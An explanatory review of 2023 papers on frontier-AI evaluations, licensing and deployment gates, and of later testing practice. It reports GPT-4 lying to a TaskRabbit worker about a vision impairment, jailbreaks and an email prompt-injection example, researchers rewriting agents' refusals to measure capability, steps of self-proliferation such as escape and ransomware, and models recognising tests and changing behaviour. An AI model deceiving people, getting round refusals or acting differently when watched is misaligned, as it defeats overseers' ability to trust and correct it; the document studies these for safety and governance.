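# Evaluations, Licensing and Deployment Gates in the 2023 Papers on Frontier AI Regulation

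## What did the 2023 papers propose, and who wrote them?

In 2023, researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks published papers on how developers and governments should handle the most capable AI models. Their common proposal was that developers should test these models for dangerous abilities, and that the results should determine whether a company may train or release a model. Some authors also wanted governments to require a license to release such a model. Two papers set out these proposals most fully. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) argued for testing, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed a plan for regulation based on testing.

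The timing of the papers had a lot to do with OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, according to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). In late March, more than 1,100 people from the technology industry, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, according to Business2Community.

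At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI rules on May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended that a new agency oversee and license the most capable models, as MediaPost reported in *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI*. Nine days later Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer OpenAI used to train its models, endorsed the idea in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023). So two leading AI companies had already publicly backed licensing when Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July.

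### The basic terms

A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they recommend apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They exclude narrow models, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can regulate them.

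They also concede that the definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. Shevlane and colleagues use "frontier" more loosely, for models that are close to or beyond the abilities of the best existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or behavior. Toner and Fist point out in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that a definition based on danger will in time cover models far behind the state of the art, while one based on novelty moves as the field advances. They prefer novelty because they think governments most need to watch the models that nobody yet understands.

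An evaluation is an empirical test of a model's properties. Developers in 2023 already ran evaluations for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, while an alignment evaluation tests whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It tends to rise with capability and is fairly easy to measure, so several authors used it as a rough test of which models rules should cover. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a possible threshold, which was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model.

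Registration is a duty to tell the government about a model or its developer, without needing permission. Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. A deployment gate is a point at which a developer must meet stated conditions before releasing a model or releasing it more widely. A company can set a gate for itself, so a gate need not involve a license.

### The papers

Shevlane and colleagues wrote mainly about what developers should do. They wanted evaluations before, during and after training, and wanted developers to delay a training run or stop a release if the results were serious enough. They said little about government, but suggested that in "mature governance regimes" a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

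The same month, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported how much support such practices had among experts. The team, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, wrote 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do and sent them to 92 experts. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 51 experts who replied, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and the same share supported third-party audits.

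Those figures come from experts the team chose for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, as well as their availability and willingness to take part. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more (1.54 on average) than academics did (1.16). Notifying a state body before deployment scored 0.9, which still indicates agreement but was among the five lowest results.

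Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably not be enough and proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for writing safety standards; registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing; and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement might mean fines from a supervisory authority, or licenses for wide release and perhaps for development. But they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could be too burdensome for the AI systems of 2023. Microsoft was less hesitant about licensing, and its *Governing AI* backs licenses for developing and deploying highly capable models, and further licenses for the data centers that run them.

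Others wanted to start by collecting information about models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model. Registration would differ from licensing because a developer would only have to disclose these facts, not show that the model was safe. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on the subject, likewise thought that a registry was ready to implement but that licenses to train models were premature, partly because experts had not agreed on a set of tests.

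In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international body certify countries rather than companies, and that member states refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. In October, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for registration of frontier systems and for regulators to have access before release. They asked governments only to be ready to license the development of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as ones that could escape human control.

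The papers therefore agree much more about giving governments information than about giving them a veto.

| Date (2023) | Paper | Authors | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues (core) | 21 people, 13 of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic | Test for dangerous capabilities and alignment; let results guide training, release and security |
| May | Schuett and colleagues (core) | Seven GovAI researchers | Survey of experts on 50 safety practices, as a basis for standards |
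| May 25 | Microsoft | Company; foreword by its president, Brad Smith | A new regulator; licenses for highly capable models and their data centers |
| July 6 | Anderljung and colleagues (core) | 24 people from companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm | Safety standards, registration and reporting, enforcement; licensing as an option |
| July 12 | Hadfield and colleagues | A professor, a think-tank president and a technology publisher | Compulsory confidential registry; no use of unregistered models |
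| July | Koessler and Schuett | Two GovAI researchers | Ten risk-assessment techniques from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, for use alongside evaluations |
| August 25 | Trager and colleagues | 12 people, mostly academics, two at Microsoft | International certification of countries, enforced through trade |
| October 24 | Bengio and colleagues | 24 people, nearly all academics | Registration, regulator access before release, readiness to license development |
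| October 26 | Toner and Fist | Two think-tank researchers | Government visibility and a registry first; stricter duties later |

### The authors

"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, has 21 authors. Thirteen worked for companies whose own models the evaluations would examine: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4.

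Anderljung and colleagues are a more mixed group. Eight of the 24 list an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. One of the four at OpenAI is Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor who had advised the company since 2018. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. OpenAI's part in the drafting was larger than these counts indicate. Only three people have the fullest credit in the author note, for writing and research as well as for setting the paper's direction: Markus Anderljung of GovAI and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe.

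According to the same note, the group is so large that being listed as an author does not necessarily mean endorsing every claim, nor does it mean that the author's employer does. Some authors may have contributed by giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. It would therefore be wrong to cite the paper as OpenAI or Microsoft policy, or as evidence that all 24 authors support licensing.

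Seven people appear on both papers: Anderljung, Leung, Shahar Avin, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone. Every other paper in the table except Microsoft's shares at least one author with the three core papers. Anderljung also worked on the expert survey, Hadfield worked on the registry proposal and Bengio's paper, and Toner's co-author, Timothy Fist, helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Toner sat unpaid on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which she disclosed at the end of her piece with Fist. When these papers agree, it is partly because the same people were talking to each other, so their agreement is not separate confirmation.

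### The three problems

Many existing and proposed AI laws dealt with the settings in which people use AI, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these laws were useful but likely to miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

A large model can have unexpected capabilities because its developers do not choose each skill it learns. Its overall error on the training task tends to fall smoothly as the developer adds data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The authors' examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the authors acknowledge. Even without them, capabilities could still be unexpected, because nobody can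 test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do.

Users also keep finding new abilities in a model after its release. The paper calls changes that raise a released model's abilities "post-deployment enhancements". A user might fine-tune the model (train it further on specialized data), connect it to a search engine, or just add "Let's think step by step" to a question. A model may therefore be able to do more months after it passed its tests, even if its developer has not changed it. And since nobody can foresee which users will find a dangerous ability, a regulator who watches only a few sensitive industries may miss it.

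The deployment safety problem would exist even if developers knew exactly what their models could do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary text. An email that looks harmless to its recipient might direct an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Better defenses would help with both, but the same output could still be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees. A model that writes good copy for a company can also write it for a propagandist. The unexpected capabilities problem makes deployment safety harder, because a developer may have to guard against abilities it has not discovered.

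In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Models proliferate when developers publish them, rivals reproduce them, or someone steals or leaks them. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

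Anderljung and colleagues say that their examples are not necessarily typical, and the evidence on imitation is weaker than the evidence on leaks. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA, but according to a footnote in the paper, the method seems not to match the larger model's capabilities. A leaked copy has all the capabilities of the original. A model can also be stolen before its developer decides whether to release it, and a gate at release can't prevent that. This is one of the main reasons Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply during development as well.

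## How was a dangerous-capability evaluation supposed to work?

Shevlane and colleagues gave the fullest account of the method. They wanted tests for "extreme risks", meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also included severe social and political disruption, such as a war between states. Developers already ran tests for many smaller harms but had built very few for harm of this size.

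The proposed evaluations left out the risk of a model doing an important job badly, since existing accuracy tests could catch that. They also left out risks that depend mostly on how AI interacts with wider economic and political forces, because testing a model reveals little about them.

### Capability and propensity

A model can cause extreme harm only if it has the necessary abilities and either a person misuses them or the model applies them harmfully without being asked, which researchers call misalignment. Shevlane and colleagues therefore separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model might be able to write a convincing phishing email (one that tricks the reader into giving up a password) and still refuse every request for one. The refusal is evidence about its tendencies, but it also hides the ability from anyone trying to measure it.

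"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Good behavior in tests would not change this classification. The rule is cautious, but users do find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the weights can retrain the model. A developer could still release such a model if it had very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model would behave as intended.

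Shevlane and colleagues expected evidence of alignment to be the hardest to get. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. They suggested testing behavior in as many settings as possible, including "honeypots" built to tempt a model into misbehaving, and studying the model's internal workings. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that controllability, the extent to which a model reliably does what its user or developer intends, might be harder to test than dangerous capabilities.

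Anderljung and colleagues also wanted evaluations to compare the risk of harm with and without the model. They considered a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases that risk. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. A tester therefore needs both the model's score and a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine.

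### The nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, and noted that the list was incomplete.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Make false statements believable, keep track of what to withhold, impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
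| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to unexpected obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones, for dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is being trained, tested or used, and know facts about itself |
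| Self-proliferation | Escape its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems |

To carry out a cyberattack, a model would have to find a vulnerability, write a program that exploits it, and then make good decisions inside the network while evading human staff and security software. A tester can set up a deliberately vulnerable system and record how far the model gets. A coding assistant could also insert subtle bugs into its users' software, so a tester would check the code it writes for them.

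Self-proliferation requires several abilities. A model might escape by exploiting a flaw in the system it runs on or by persuading an engineer to help. It would then need to earn money, perhaps through freelance work or ransomware, rent servers, and operate other AI systems on them. Testers break this sequence into separate tasks and supervise each one, to avoid letting a model attempt the whole thing.

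Situational awareness is on the list because a model that can recognize a test could behave differently during it. A tester would check whether the model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and whether it can identify which company trained it or who has administrative access to its servers. Developers now measure this. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts.

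The most dangerous scenarios combine several capabilities. A model does not need to have all of them, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system may supply those it lacks. A low score on one test therefore does not rule out such a scenario.

### Tests from before training to after release

Testing was supposed to start before the new model existed. A developer would examine weaker models, either from earlier training runs or from small experiments done in preparation for the new one, and try to forecast what the larger model could do. If a dangerous ability grew steadily with scale, the developer might be able to predict it. The forecast would go into a risk assessment for the planned training run.

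Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers commonly save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run extreme-risk evaluations at regular intervals during training. If a result was worrying, staff could study the cause, change the data or training method, or train a smaller model instead. They were supposed to fix the underlying problem, because a change that only improved the test score would leave the danger in place and make it harder to detect.

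Before release, the developer would test the model again and write a deployment risk assessment covering whether to release it and with what safeguards. The authors suggested that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum length for this stage, including the time that outside testers get. They also thought a model might need testing before internal use, because a company's own engineers may use it heavily before any customer does, and a coding assistant that inserts vulnerabilities could do damage inside the company too.

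The developer would then release the model gradually, giving more people access as evidence of its safety built up. Testing would continue because users discover new abilities and because the developer may retrain the model or connect it to new tools. Staff would watch how people used it and design new evaluations based on what they saw. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, and another before any large update.

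### Who would do the testing

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evidence from the developer's own evaluations, from outside researchers and from external auditors.

The developer's staff know how they built the model and can work with it more directly than outsiders who send it requests through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). The staff can also test unfinished checkpoints and versions without safety training. But they work for a company that wants to release the model. The authors suggested a safety evaluation team that would be separate from the people building the model and report directly to the company's leaders.

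Outside researchers would usually work through an API. They might explore the model freely or investigate one property, and they could ask questions the developer hadn't thought of. But a researcher who could only send prompts might never learn what the model could do after further training.

An auditor's job is to judge, or help judge, whether a model is safe to train or release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to require audits of developers' risk assessments as well as their models. An auditor could then check whether the company's evidence supported its decision, which prompting the model would not reveal. Few organizations could do this work in 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues called external auditing under-developed.

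Outside testers would need more than access for their scrutiny to be useful. Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to have experience with the newest models and to test under conditions close to real use. Testers would also need enough time and money, because a shallow audit could create false confidence. The results would then go to the public or to a regulator.

### What makes a good evaluation

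Both papers list the qualities that evaluations should have. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests that cover as many routes to extreme harm as possible and include deliberate searches for faults. The evaluations should combine automated tests with human testers, and studies of the model's behavior with studies of its internals. Testers should examine the model at different stages of development, with and without added tools, and use prompting or further training to bring out hidden abilities, a process called elicitation. They should eventually be able to rule out that a model is only pretending to be safe. The tests should also be safe to run, range widely in difficulty so that progress shows up early, and produce some results that non-specialists can understand.

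Anderljung and colleagues called for evaluations that are standardized, objective, efficient, automatable, safe to perform and strongly indicative of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They also wanted tests to protect confidential information, and someone with legitimate authority to settle any difficult trade-offs a test involves. Most of this would help a regulator who has to apply the same test to several companies and defend the result, while the list by Shevlane and colleagues is more useful to a researcher worried about missing something.

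These aims conflict in places, even within one paper. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests to rely as little as possible on human input or an evaluator's judgment, but a few paragraphs later they say that drawing out a new model's capabilities is often an "art" that requires creativity and experienced testers. Evaluators can easily run an automated test on every checkpoint and compare the scores, but it covers only what its designers thought of. An expert can follow up a strange answer, though another expert might rate the same model differently. Shevlane and colleagues ask for both kinds of test, but someone must still decide what to do when the results conflict.

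Standardization also makes a test easier to cheat on. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the next model's training data, or a company can train on them deliberately. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest that auditors keep some tests private. Safety and realism also conflict, because a simulated environment protects the public but may be easier or harder than the real one.

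### The tests that existed in 2023

The best-known early example was the test of GPT-4 by ARC Evals, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team had early access to several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it and never had the final version. They connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

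In a famous exchange from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. The episode is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person in conversation, but poor evidence that it could act alone. Shevlane and colleagues cite it as an example of how an evaluation can itself expose people to harm.

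ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model and fine-tune it.

At the end of the year, the same team, by then renamed METR, published a more detailed study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. Unlike Shevlane and colleagues, the team did not require the model to escape from its developer, because they wanted the test to remain useful if somebody stole the weights.

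The researchers built four agents, each combining a language model with a program that gave it a goal, carried out its commands and showed it the results. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's Harvard login by phishing (the student had agreed to take part). The tasks were chosen to be easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent capable of replication should complete most or all of them. If an agent failed most of them, the researchers could conclude that it was far from being able to replicate.

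Both models had been trained to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often refused. Because the researchers were measuring ability, they edited these refusals and let the agent continue. Changing "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" was usually enough. In one phishing run they made ten such edits, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions.

The agents completed the task in nine of 48 runs and partly completed it in three. All four agents found the password, but none finished any of the eight hardest tasks. The phishing agent researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. The Claude agent was asked to make sure its own program always restarted, but it issued a command that would have shut the program down if the program had been running on the same machine.

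Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own. They did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, or even to better agents built on the same models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, and they thought fine-tuning for helpfulness might be the reason. The older version could also process less text at a time, which might also explain the difference. The comparison still supports testing at several stages, since a result from one version may not hold for the next.

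The study's safety measures also made it less realistic. The researchers intercepted the agents' messages to real people and sometimes played the recipients themselves. This protected the public, but the researchers did not learn how a real target would have reacted.

OpenAI's other tests of GPT-4 relied more on experts. Outside cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. A chemistry tester gave the model tools to search the literature and check suppliers, and used it to find purchasable compounds similar to a leukemia drug. The drug was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound.

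Google DeepMind was working on tests of manipulation. In its game "Make-me-say", the model has to get a person to say a particular word, and the person doesn't know this is the aim. The word is harmless, so researchers could measure whether a model can steer someone without the person noticing. Shevlane and colleagues describe the game in one sentence and give no results.

Within a year of these papers, developers were running replication tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps.

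### How testers work in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots and now also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on an Anthropic model in April. In one, called "capture-the-flag", the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute sorts these challenges by difficulty, runs each several times and caps the amount of text the model may process. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed a challenge at that level before April 2025.

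The other kind of test checks whether a model can combine these skills. The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview captured the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version captured the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

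Shevlane and colleagues had asked for something close to this, with tasks of widely varying difficulty and a score that shows partial progress. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to add active defenses to its tests.

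Anthropic's practice follows the 2023 workflow quite closely. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers two configurations of one model; Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. Staff tested several snapshots from the training process, including a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing that version serves the same purpose as overriding refusals by hand, though imperfectly, because it still occasionally refused. The company ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside testers, including METR, for some. According to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it also reviews models before its own staff use them.

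For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic used automated tests and set a score for each that would count as notable. On two long virology tasks, that score was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The model met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory.

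Human experts also tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of the general biologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the difference in expertise.

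Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, partly because it was generally more capable than earlier models the company already treated this way. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the experts needed for new weapons, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

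## Can testing show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but when a model fails to complete a dangerous task, the tester knows only that it failed under those conditions. That is not enough for a deployment gate, which allows the developer to release the model because it failed.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the result is good evidence of safety only if testers drew out the best the model can do and covered every serious threat. The model must also behave in use as it did in the test, and its abilities must not grow much after release. The 2023 papers relied on these four assumptions to some extent, but also explained why each might be false. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient". They warned of overtrust, in which developers release risky models because test results give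 them a false sense of security.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, regulation that doesn't require enough testing before release may fail to prevent severe risks. They used the same unpredictability to explain the limits of testing, adding in the next paragraph that a foundation model could be good at so many tasks that it is "nearly impossible to exhaustively test for them". Tests can still catch some dangers. When models surprise their developers more often, there is more reason to test them, but people learn less from tests that find nothing.

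### What a run of failures proves

Even if all the conditions hold, the number of attempts limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts at a task and fails every time, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's replication test. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 100 straight failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3%, but not that it is zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 attempts more than a third of the time.

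A 3% success rate could be dangerous. An attacker using such a model would have an even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the limit.)

That many attempts might be feasible for short questions, but not for tasks that take an AI agent hours. METR launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model on all its software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

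How low the rate needs to be depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked and easily try again, but someone growing a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt and never learn which of the model's instructions was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts at the same task often aren't. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model can do each task either every time or never, and it fails all ten attempts at each of ten tasks. Those 100 failures are only as informative as ten, so the tester can say only that the model would fail at least 74% of similar tasks, rather than 97%. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more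 from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

### Drawing out the best performance

These limits apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. If somebody finds a better way to use the model, its success rate could be far higher. Testers use elicitation to try to find such methods first, but Shevlane and colleagues warned of "capability overhang", meaning abilities that researchers haven't noticed in a model. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Before then, a careful tester could have reported low scores that were accurate for the test but underestimated the model's abilities.

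The test setup can determine whether a model passes a deployment gate. Suppose the limit for a dangerous ability is a score of 80%, and a model scores 70% on the standard setup but 100% on a setup adapted to that model. The developer could release the model after the first test but not after the second.

METR now makes elicitation a separate stage of its evaluations. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a program to give it tools and manage its work, and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. Then they run the main tests and check whether the time and text limits on each run were too tight. This makes the model less likely to fail for a trivial reason, but it doesn't show how much better the model would do if someone worked on it for another six months.

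A testing method that works on one model may also fail on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. Prompts that led one model to answer accurately could leave another doing little better than guessing. A regulator who required identical prompts for every model, for fairness, might therefore underestimate what some models can do.

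Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and information, as ARC did with GPT-4. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This is an improvement on 2023, but it makes an outside tester's conclusion depend partly on whether the developer's answers are true.

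### Threats that nobody tested

Testers mostly find the dangers they thought to look for. Shevlane and colleagues conceded that it is hard to anticipate every route to extreme harm. A very capable model might find strategies no person had considered. Some of the danger also depends on factors outside the model. The model might later use newer models as tools, or society might be less resilient than the testers had assumed.

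Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers had learned a lot about their models from users. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. The discovery was harmless, but no list of dangerous capabilities would have led a tester to try that string. They also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of the things the model can do.

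Testers also cannot safely assume that a model that does badly in one field will do badly in others. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It expects that time horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude. A model's failure at hacking is therefore weak evidence about whether it could plan a virology experiment.

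More varied tests would help, but nobody can calculate how much danger they would still miss. When testers have tried a task many times, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on the model's success rate at that task, but they can't do this for a threat nobody has imagined.

### Models that recognize a test

A test is also a poor guide if the model acts differently when nobody is testing it. One reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for not relying on behavioral tests alone was "deceptive alignment", in which a model that understands its situation deliberately shows the desired behavior during an evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues noted that researchers already knew of machine-learning models behaving differently in testing and in use. They thought this would be particularly worrying if a dangerous behavior first appeared after release.

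In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether language models can recognize tests, according to Li and colleagues. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

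Li and colleagues, of LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given one randomly chosen test transcript and one randomly chosen real transcript, it will rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Among the models studied from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

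These scores measure what a model can recognize when asked directly. They don't show whether it would notice without being asked, or act differently if it did. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, on the untested assumption that the models answer honestly. Their examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble the conversations a company handles every day. The writing style of the model in a transcript also influenced the answers. In one experiment on transcripts of real use, the identity of that model explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

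Models have also raised the subject unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Anthropic's later finding for Claude Mythos 5.2 is more worrying because the belief that it was being tested affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

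A model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7 for every model. This alone doesn't prove that the models use the distinction, because the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways that a classifier can pick up. But Li and colleagues report that in several other studies, altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-related behavior.

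More realistic wording may help less as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examined models with fewer than 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). The smallest reacted to a few telltale phrases. Models nearer 12 billion parameters relied more on reasoning about the situation and on memories of known tests. Making an invented company or crime believable is harder for a tester than removing a telltale phrase.

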